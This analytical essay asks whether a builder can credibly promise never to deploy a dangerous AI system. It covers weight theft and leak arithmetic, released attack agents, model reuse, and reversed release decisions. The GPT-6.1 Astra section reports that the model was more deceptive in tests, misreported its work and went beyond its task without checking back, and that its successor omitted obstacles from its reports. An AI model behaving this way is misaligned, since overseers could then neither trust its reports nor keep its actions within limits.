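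She would also have to maintain the defence after the test ended. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated its internal model, encrypted it and moved the weights to restricted storage. But as METR had pointed out in 2025, training a model is harder to undo than using it. Switching a model off ends the risks of internal use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

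## Theft, leaks and publication

A builder who has switched off her model still has to prevent others from running it. Someone could steal or leak the weights. She could also release the model or its code herself, or publish a paper that explains how to build another one.

### What a thief gets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, one of the best models of the time. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

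A copy of a model's weights is much more useful to a criminal than access to a public chatbot. People can sometimes trick a chatbot into helping with a crime, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that such tricks may produce unsafe behaviour only temporarily. Someone with the weights can make a version with no restrictions and run it where nobody is watching. If the builder made the model dangerous on purpose, it may have no safeguards to remove.

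Nor can the builder get the model back. She can delete her own copy, but this does nothing to anyone else's.

The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and within weeks anyone could download them online. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and says there has arguably been one other.

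LLaMA is an imperfect precedent for a system that nobody is meant to use. Meta had already given the weights to people outside the company, so it had deployed the model in the sense used here, and it had to trust all those people not to leak it. A builder who shares the weights with no one can prevent leaks more easily. Meta later committed to limiting access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models to staff who need it for their jobs, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

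Keeping a system undeployed also protects it from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Outsiders can't do this to a model they can't query. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say six firms based in China distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale.

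### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's report defines five levels of security for a model's weights, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Security level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
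| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5, and specialists were still working out its requirements when the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was published. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

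*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can probably keep out criminals but not a determined foreign government. This is an outsider's estimate, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is less favourable. It says companies either don't claim to be secure against hacker groups or make dubious claims that they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment about security.

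Some of the commitments are also conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which recommends roughly SL4 for models that reach a certain level of automating AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt this level of security. A company with such a policy can agree that a model needs strong protection without promising to provide it alone. Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies do, because the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

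In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI tested these defences uninvited, using one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the firm said that the researchers then reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds much of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says that this repository contains no model weights and that the company has since taken steps against similar attacks.

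However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. This is some evidence, though not strong, that stealing weights is hard or that few people have seriously tried. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original and has no reason to announce the theft, and companies may know of attempts that they haven't made public. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has asked five companies for data on every known attempt.

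A model that nobody uses could be harder to steal than these estimates suggest. RAND assumed that companies need to keep their models available online, which limits how far the models can be isolated. A builder who never intends to run her model again can put the weights on a disk in a safe. If few people know the model exists, fewer will try to steal it. METR objects to developing models in secret but concedes that secrecy gives some protection.

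But an unreleased model could also be less secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies may never evaluate some of their internal models, including variants made for safety research, and so may never discover that these need stronger security. Those variants include models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. RAND notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or prevent someone copying them. Research models can be far smaller, and a thief could carry one out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

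### The arithmetic of "never"

Even good security leaves some chance of a leak each year, and these chances add up. Suppose that the probability of a leak in any one year is $p$, whatever happened in earlier years. The model then has a probability of $1 - p$ of getting through one year safely, and of $(1 - p)^n$ of getting through $n$ years. The probability of at least one leak is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one leak in } n \text{ years}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

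If the yearly chance of a leak, $p$, is 1%, the chance of a leak over 20 years is about 18%. If the builder deletes the weights after one year, the total risk is 1%. To keep them for 20 years at that same total risk, she would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of $p$ for any laboratory. The years are also unlikely to be independent, because a weakness that exists this year will often still exist next year, but this kind of dependence makes little difference here. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the builder's security is perfect and a 50% chance that it has a lasting flaw that gives thieves a 2% chance of success each year. The risk in the first year is again 1%, and over 20 years it is about 17% instead of 18%.

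It matters more that $p$ can change. Attackers get better tools, as Hacktron's use of an AI model suggests, and a laboratory may lose interest in guarding an old project. But the damage from a leak may shrink over time. If publicly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a thief who stole a ten-year-old general-purpose model might get nothing he couldn't download for free. This is less reassuring if the model has a dangerous trait that nobody else has trained into a model.

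The risk of a leak also rises with the number of copies. If 100 research groups each hold the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. This may help explain why LLaMA's weights became public so quickly.

If $p$ doesn't fall towards zero, the probability of a leak approaches certainty the longer the weights exist. A builder who plans to keep them indefinitely therefore can't honestly say "never". She can make the claim nearly true by deleting the weights and all backups soon, provided nobody has already copied them. A builder who says her model will never be used, but keeps the weights in case they become useful, should expect people to ask which she means.

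### Released code and models

Researchers often release a paper's code or model so that others can check the results. An outsider then gets a working system, perhaps with instructions, without having to steal it. Such a release is deployment in the sense used here, even if the researcher calls the system a prototype and never runs it again.

Taking the files down later helps only a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for many casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can still find it if anyone has kept a copy or posted it elsewhere. The builder also can't make everyone install a fix for a fault she discovers after release, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for all users at once.

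*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines how researchers handle this risk when they build AI agents that attack computer systems. The agents do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A criminal could use the same agent without permission. Happe and Cito also observe that an agent's potential for harm grows as the language models that drive it improve. So an agent that can do little damage when released may become more dangerous without further work by its author.

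To find the papers, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and selected 35 of the 215 results. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so Happe and Cito also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early ones, and added 19. All 54 papers presented an agent that chooses and carries out attacks itself, and reported a test of it. The selection left out benchmarks, as well as chatbots that only give advice.

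They then scored each paper on 11 points, such as whether it mentions possible misuse and whether it helps defenders. They took the points from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also coded the papers, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

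| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment | 91% |
| Awareness of dual use | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Release of the source code | 39% |
| No full source code, but prompts for attacks | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7% |
| Nothing about whether the code is available | 43% |

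Measures to protect the experiment include running the agent in a sealed-off environment and having a person approve its commands. They keep the agent from doing damage during the research, but someone who downloads the code can remove them. Concrete measures against misuse include restricting access to the agent and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. If general security advice also counts as a measure against misuse, the share rises from 15% to 33%.

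Most researchers who released their code or prompts were aware of the danger. Of their papers, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of the others. Perhaps researchers who plan a release are more likely to think about misuse, or feel more need to discuss it. But of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, only seven reported a concrete measure to address the danger.

The audit can't show how much harm these agents have done, if any. Happe and Cito judged only "what is visible in the papers", and they treat a missing measure as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct. Some authors may have kept their code private for safety without mentioning it. The released agents mostly automate known attacks, so a skilled criminal may gain little from them. The audit also covers only public papers, so its figures don't show how often researchers build dangerous systems and tell nobody about them.

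At least 21 of the 54 teams built an agent for research, with no plan to attack anyone, and released it to the public. A reader who hears that a dangerous system is "only for research" therefore has reason to ask who can get the code.

### Published methods

A researcher can also keep the code and weights private but publish the method. Readers can then learn how to make a similar system. They still have to build it and, if the model is large, pay for the training, but they no longer have to find out what works.

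The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* for the risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone to cause it, if it spreads. A paper on a dangerous AI design could pose this risk even if its author never builds anything. Even a paper with little detail may be hazardous, because a reader who learns that an approach works has a reason to try it.

Methods are harder to keep secret than weights, even when no paper is published. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, identifies 44 ways in which an AI company's techniques and know-how could get out. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these techniques. The report's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Protecting it from the most capable states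 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff and restrictions on travel and remote work.

Several breaches at AI companies have exposed knowledge of this sort. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, although OpenAI says the hacker reached only message channels open to the whole company. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. The Indian Express reports that in October the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The court has not yet decided that case.

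A builder can delete every copy of a model's weights, but her colleagues may still know how to train another. If she has published the method, thousands of people may have read the paper before she retracts it. So even if the original system is never used, the public may still be exposed to others like it.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication reply that keeping dangerous work secret leaves the people who protect computer systems less prepared than those who attack them. Security researchers have long studied malicious software partly for this reason. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument about AI. They urged policymakers not to prohibit models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that when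 attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate the attacks.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support. When the company investigated the attack, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked its attempts at reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used models with open weights instead. If every capable model had been closed, the company would have had a harder time working out what had happened.

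This is a good reason to let defenders have capable general-purpose models, but a weaker reason to publish every dangerous design. Hugging Face needed a model that would help it analyse an attack, and that model didn't have to be built to be malicious. A published attack agent can be more useful to defenders, like the public tools that search software for weaknesses. But Happe and Cito found that only 31% of the papers included any advice for defenders, and only 7% included advice specific to attacks by language models. Authors who justify publication as a help to defenders ought to include some help for them.

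### Restricted access

A builder can let other people learn from her system without publishing all of it. She can report her results but leave out the details needed to repeat them. She can also let selected people use the system while she keeps the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several such arrangements, in which users reach the model only through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or adapt it to their needs without downloading it. A builder can also start with a small group and admit more people as she learns about the risks.

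OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. Because the models run on OpenAI's own computers, the company can monitor how people use them and shut out anyone who misuses them. Meta gave up that control when it shared LLaMA's weights, as would a researcher who emailed a model's weights to approved colleagues.

Vetting can still fail. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its model Mythos Preview. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model on the day the programme started, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. People who can query a model can also try to distil it, so a builder who grants access gives up some of the protection of keeping everyone out.

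Happe and Cito also point out that somebody has to decide who gets access, and may do so unfairly. A large security firm can probably prove its trustworthiness more easily than a student or a small hospital can, although the hospital may need the protection more.

Restricting access to a few people is often a better policy than posting the weights online, but it is still deployment, so the builder can no longer say that nobody will use her system. She must be able to explain whom she gave access to, why, and how quickly she could revoke it.

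## Reuse of the design and reversal of the decision

A dangerous system can end up in use even if nobody steals or publishes it. Its builder may reuse the code, data or ideas in another system, or she may change her mind and release the original. She may have good reasons for either, and neither requires her to break a rule.

### One line of code

Reuse can take very little work. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) asked whether people who can build an ethical robot can also build an unethical one. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with two marked spots that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red robot stood in for a human who headed for one of the buttons without knowing which was right. A blue robot had this information and could help.

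The blue robot ran a program called the Ethical Layer. About once a second, the program worked out from the red robot's direction which button it was heading for. It then considered five actions for the blue robot, which could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. For each action, the program predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed. It gave each robot's predicted position a score:

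$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

Here $d$ is the robot's distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 for a robot standing on the wrong button and approaches 1 as the distance grows. The blue robot then took the action with the best result, unless the results were too similar for the choice to matter.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment three times with different definitions of "best". In the table, $q_h$ is the score of the red robot, which played the human, and $q_r$ is the score of the blue robot.

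| Version | Quantity to maximise | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Pointed out the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_r$ | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield's three robot programs differ in a single line. To protect people, a robot has to predict what will hurt them, and a robot meant to hurt them can use the same predictions. The two researchers considered requiring each robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They still favour building ethical robots, but conclude that engineers can't prevent misuse on their own and that governments need to legislate.

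This was a small demonstration, and the "human" was a robot that always followed advice. The change was also unusually easy because the programmers had written the robot's aim as a separate line. A large language model has no such line, so changing its tendencies usually takes fine-tuning. That is still much cheaper than building a model from scratch, so the broader point holds.

Suppose a researcher builds the aggressive version and promises never to use it. Most of her program predicts what people will do, and a colleague who wants to build a helpful robot could reuse that entire part. The researcher might keep her promise while nearly everything she wrote is sold in the colleague's robot. This could be good, since the robot helps people, but it is bad if the danger lies in the reused part, or if a later customer restores the line of code that made the original aggressive.

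Sometimes a later system reuses only the idea behind an earlier one, as when Veness and colleagues built a working agent that approximates AIXI. A promise about one system does not cover later systems that reuse its idea.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent case of reuse involves a much larger system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

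OpenAI shelved the finished version of the model but expected to use its base for further reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

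OpenAI released another Astra model less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, after OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed it with their internet access cut off. It isn't clear whether OpenAI built the new model from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than OpenAI's previous Astra release, GPT-6 Astra, in at least one dangerous respect. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited them to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening restrictions on the public version, and says the new model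 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

One of the old faults may also have survived. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on its new models. According to the report, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles the misreporting that helped to sink GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't prove that the two models share a base, because similar training could produce the same fault in an unrelated model. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause.

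OpenAI broke no promise, since it never said that the base would go unused. More training may well be the best way to correct a faulty model, and it would be wasteful to discard a sound base because of something that went wrong later. But anyone who heard that OpenAI had shelved a deceptive model and concluded that its base would not be used either would have been mistaken. A builder who says that a system will never be deployed should therefore say whether this covers the models she makes from it.

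### What the builders promised

Builders also release systems they had earlier held back. This breaks a promise only if they had promised not to release them, and companies have usually promised much less.

GPT-2 is the best-known early case. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it would discuss it again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

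Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model can exploit software flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). Anthropic released another model of the same class in June, but in August MacRumors still described Mythos as available only to select companies.

GPT-6 Astra reached the public more quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model in August but said it would eventually release it. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, at first to businesses so they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

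Anthropic made a firmer commitment in 2023, when it pledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It revised that pledge in 2026.

| Case | What the builder said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full model would stay private for now | OpenAI released it nine months later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Only a limited group would have access | Anthropic released another model of the same class two months later |
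| GPT-6 Astra | Release would come later | OpenAI began to release it a month later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | This version would stay private, but its base would be of use | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Development would pause if safety measures fell behind | Anthropic revised the pledge after about two and a half years |

Nobody in these cases said the model would never be released. The first three rows describe delays or restrictions, and a company that delays a model is usually planning to release it. OpenAI's statement that its internal research model was "never intended for public release" describes an intention, so it could be true and OpenAI could still release the model next year.

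The pledge to pause matters more to the no-deployment argument, because it was a commitment about future conduct that the company was free to rewrite. Anthropic may have been sincere in 2023, since companies can change their plans as they learn more about the risks and face pressure from competitors. Bloomberg describes a heated battle between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A builder who says she won't release a model is also predicting how she, or whoever has replaced her, will respond to such pressure.

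Some reversals are right. If OpenAI had bound itself in 2019 never to release GPT-2, researchers would have lost a useful model, and probably no one would have been safer. The builder of a dangerous system has to choose between keeping the option of deploying it later and guaranteeing that she never will.

### The bomb built against Germany

The makers of the first atomic bombs had an honourable reason to build them, but it disappeared before the bombs were ready. The philosopher John Forge uses the physicist Leo Szilard to illustrate this in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, a 2007 essay on weapons design. From 1935 Szilard pressed for research into whether such a bomb was possible, because he feared German scientists would make one for the Nazis. His fear grew in 1938, when two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. He wanted the Allies to have the knowledge so that they could deter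 Germany from using a bomb or stop it in some other way.

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that began in 1942, had produced three bombs by the summer of 1945. By then Germany had surrendered, and it was clear that the Germans had never come close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already resigned, but most of the scientists carried on. In June a committee under James Franck, which included Szilard, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had then refused to surrender. The petition never reached Truman. In August the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, killing perhaps 200,000 people, most of them civilians.

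The scientists disagreed about how the bomb should be used. Farrington Daniels, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, surveyed 150 of them. About 15% wanted the military to use it in whatever way would best bring about surrender with few Allied casualties. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan first, followed by full use if Japan still didn't surrender. A further 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese witnesses, and 11% wanted no use beyond a public demonstration. Only 2% wanted to keep the bomb out of combat and maintain total secrecy about it, which was the option closest to a promise of non-deployment.

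The comparison with AI is limited because neither Szilard nor the government that paid for the bomb ever promised that nobody would use it. But the case does show that a builder's reason for starting a project doesn't bind the people who control the result. Szilard could write reports and collect signatures, but he didn't get to decide whether to use the bomb. A researcher at an AI company is in much the same position if she assures the public that her employer will never release a model. Her employer can speak with more authority, but it can't speak for a future board of directors, a company that buys the business, or a government that decides it needs the model.

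### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge thinks this problem affects all weapons research. He points out that the first product of such research is a design, which doesn't wear out. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union. Most of the rifles from that period have rusted away, but people have made new ones from the same design ever since, for wars of liberation, wars of conquest and the murder of civilians. Forge's oldest example is the onager, an ancient catapult that enthusiasts still build.

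Forge starts from the principle, which most people accept, that it is wrong to harm others without justification. He adds what he calls the means principle, that it is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. A designer who only does calculations in a laboratory therefore can't defend her work by saying that she harms nobody. Whether the harm is justified depends on who uses the weapon, against whom and why. The designer can't know this, because her design will still exist after the war she designed it for.

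Forge argues that a designer can't prevent misuse by choosing which weapons to design, because people can misuse any of them. A missile shield lets a country attack others with less fear of retaliation, even though it sounds purely defensive. A bomb precise enough to hit a bridge and spare the hospital next to it can also be aimed at the hospital. Weapons built for deterrence can be used in other ways too, and Forge says that the United States rearmed cruise missiles from the Cold War and used them in the Gulf Wars. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot raises the same problem.

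Forge's view of weapons research has become stricter. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) held that engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm, but allowed exceptions only when there was "a strong assurance" that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. In the essay on Kalashnikov, he advised young scientists to do weapons research only when their country faced an immediate threat. He proposed that they form a collective, keep the copyright or patent on their work, and license it to weapons makers until the threat had passed, when any remaining weapons should be destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian. By 2019 he had concluded that weapons research is never permissible.

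The later view follows if a designer must *know* that the harm will be justified, but that standard is very demanding. Surgeons and judges also risk causing serious harm without knowing the outcome, and most people think they act rightly if they have good evidence and take proper care. Forge himself raises the case of a nuclear scientist whose country is threatened by a much stronger one. If she refuses to work on a deterrent, people may die as a result, and she can't foresee those deaths any better than the deaths her work might cause.

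Forge's earlier view is more plausible, and it bears directly on the no-deployment argument. A builder who says her system will never be used is offering an assurance, and by Forge's early standard that assurance would have to be strong. Meeting that standard would take more than her sincerity. Kalashnikov was presumably sincere, but he had no control over who copied his rifle.

### Whether this condemns all knowledge

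An obvious objection is that almost any knowledge can be used after the project that produced it ends. A chemist who studies fertiliser can't know whether somebody will use her results to make explosives, just as Vanderelst and Winfield can't know what others will do with their robot's program. If unforeseeable uses make research wrong, hardly any research is permissible, and Forge would have to condemn mathematicians as well as arms makers.

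He can reply that, as he writes, "the whole point of a weapon" is to kill people and destroy things, so a weapons designer knowingly provides the means to harm. The chemist doesn't, or at least not in the same sense. She is as ignorant of the future as the weapons designer, but she isn't relying on it to justify a product whose function is to do harm.

This reply protects most science. It also gives a clear answer for some AI systems. Forge's argument applies to an agent designed to shut down hospitals just as it does to a rifle. In other cases it is harder to say what a system is for. A penetration-testing agent breaks into computers to make them safer. Researchers may also train a model to have a dangerous trait so that they can study that trait, in which case the model has a harmful tendency but a protective purpose.

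A system's purpose is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to help people with their work, so Forge's principle gives little reason to object to it, although OpenAI thought it too unreliable to release. The ethical robot easily passes his test, yet its program differs from the aggressive robot's by one line. Purpose may matter a good deal when people judge the builder's character. To judge whether a design will lead to harm, it is more useful to ask how much work it would take to turn it to a harmful use, and who is likely to do that work.

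### Making the promise credible

A builder's promise not to use the system is more believable if she has made the promise hard to break. She can do this by destroying the system, giving up sole control of it, or accepting a legal penalty if she breaks the promise.

Deletion is the simplest safeguard. Forge notes that plans can come back into use at any time "unless these useful plans are lost or destroyed", and the same is true of a model's weights. If the builder deletes every copy, neither she nor her successor can release the model on a whim. To keep it from being rebuilt quickly, she might also have to delete the intermediate versions saved during training, any data made specially for the project and the instructions for putting them together.

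Proving that no copies remain is difficult, though an outside auditor could check the storage records and watch the deletion. There can also be good reasons to delay deletion. A company sued over a model may have to preserve it as evidence, and investigators may want to run further tests. OpenAI's encryption of its internal research model makes theft harder, but it doesn't prevent a reversal if OpenAI still holds the key.

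Governments have had the same trouble with smallpox. After vaccination eradicated the disease, one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia kept the remaining known stocks of the virus. In 1996 the member states of the World Health Organization agreed to destroy the stocks in 1999. They then postponed the destruction several times, partly so that scientists could finish work on vaccines and treatments, and both laboratories still have the virus. The research may well justify the delay. But a commitment to destroy something later is less reliable than it sounds, because someone usually still has a use for it.

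If the builder needs to keep the system, she could share control of it, for example by encrypting the weights and splitting the key between her company and an independent body, so that neither could run the model without the other. A new chief executive who wanted to sell it would then have to persuade people with no share in the profits. The arrangement depends on the outside body's independence and security, and it fails if the company has kept another copy.

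Forge's proposal that designers keep the patent has a similar aim, since it would let them refuse permission to use the design once the emergency was over. But for a dangerous AI system, a patent would be a worse choice than secrecy. An inventor has to publish her invention to get an ordinary patent, which expires after about 20 years and would do little to restrain a criminal or a hostile government.

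A law or contract can bind people who would like to break a promise not to release a model. A company could sign a contract that lets an outside organisation sue if the company releases the model, or accept a licence that a regulator can enforce. A published policy is much weaker if the company can amend it whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Legislation can also cover builders who never promised anything.

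Governments eventually decided that banning the use of biological weapons wasn't enough. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using them in war but let states develop and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, and the convention has no inspection system that could have exposed it. A legal bar on using an AI model would have the same weakness unless someone outside the company could check what the company was running.

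These measures all burden the builder, and they would be excessive for a model that poses little danger. If she decides against them, she can still tell people that she has no plans to release the system. That is a weaker claim than saying she will never release it, and she can know that it is true.

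## What the research is worth

A builder who splits an encryption key with an outside body or submits to a regulator must think her system is worth the trouble. She can then also argue that what she learns from it justifies the risk. But this argument is hard to combine with a promise that the system will stay in the laboratory and affect nobody.

### A dilemma about usefulness

Research on a dangerous system is valuable only if it changes something that people use or do, so valuable work has effects outside the laboratory. If the system changes no product, law or decision, it does no good, and its builder takes even a small risk of theft or escape for nothing.

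People can use the findings from a dangerous system without using the system. Carmakers, for example, use measurements from crash tests to design the cars they sell, though they never sell the crashed cars. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes these as internal versions "which we are not releasing". But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss itself.

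A system can be useful even if nobody outside the laboratory ever runs it. But a builder who defends her system this way accepts that it needs a justification, which the no-deployment argument was supposed to make unnecessary. She is also responsible for the quality of her findings. If OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous ability, the company might have released weights it could never recall, and the unreleased versions would have contributed to any resulting harm by making gpt-oss look safe.

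The research is also useful only if its findings could change someone's mind. If OpenAI would have released gpt-oss whatever the tests showed, the harmful versions were of little use to it, though other developers could still have learned from them.

### When the finding is a method

The reply fails when the finding is itself a way to cause harm. One test is whether the finding would help a criminal who doesn't have the system. Knowing that the harmful versions of gpt-oss scored below another OpenAI model on most tests would hardly help him. But a list of unrepaired flaws in a hospital's software would help him a great deal, even if the builder had deleted the AI system that found them.

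The best-known case of this kind comes from drug discovery. Sean Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to design medicines. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, Ekins (2024) writes that in 2021 he needed an example of misuse for a talk at a closed conference and asked his colleague Fabio Urbina for help. They had the company's model look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug research, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

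Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published a warning in 2022. They had made none of the molecules and withheld the operational details, but still felt that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary".

The team had in effect made two findings. The first was that somebody could easily turn a drug-design model to this purpose, and companies can act on that by controlling who uses their models. The second was the list of molecules, which is much closer to a method for causing harm. The team could publish the first and withhold the second, although even the first might encourage a would-be poisoner.

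In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that the warning revealed little. He wrote that anyone who designed drugs by computer already knew these models could be reversed to find toxic molecules, and that a predicted molecule is far from a usable weapon. He added that people who want chemical weapons have little need for new ones, because the old ones are deadly enough. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to regulation that hampered research without protecting anybody.

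If von Csefalvay is right, the publication did little harm, but specialists also learned little from it. Its value would then be in persuading people outside the field. That is a benefit only if the danger is real, and he doubted that it was.

The paper got attention. Ekins lists a contact with the White House in March 2022. In June he gave a talk to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls to hinder the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, invited him to speak at its workshop on AI that month. He and his co-authors later made ten recommendations, including that companies limit access to such models, for example through waiting lists, and that researchers disclose in their publications how others could misuse the work.

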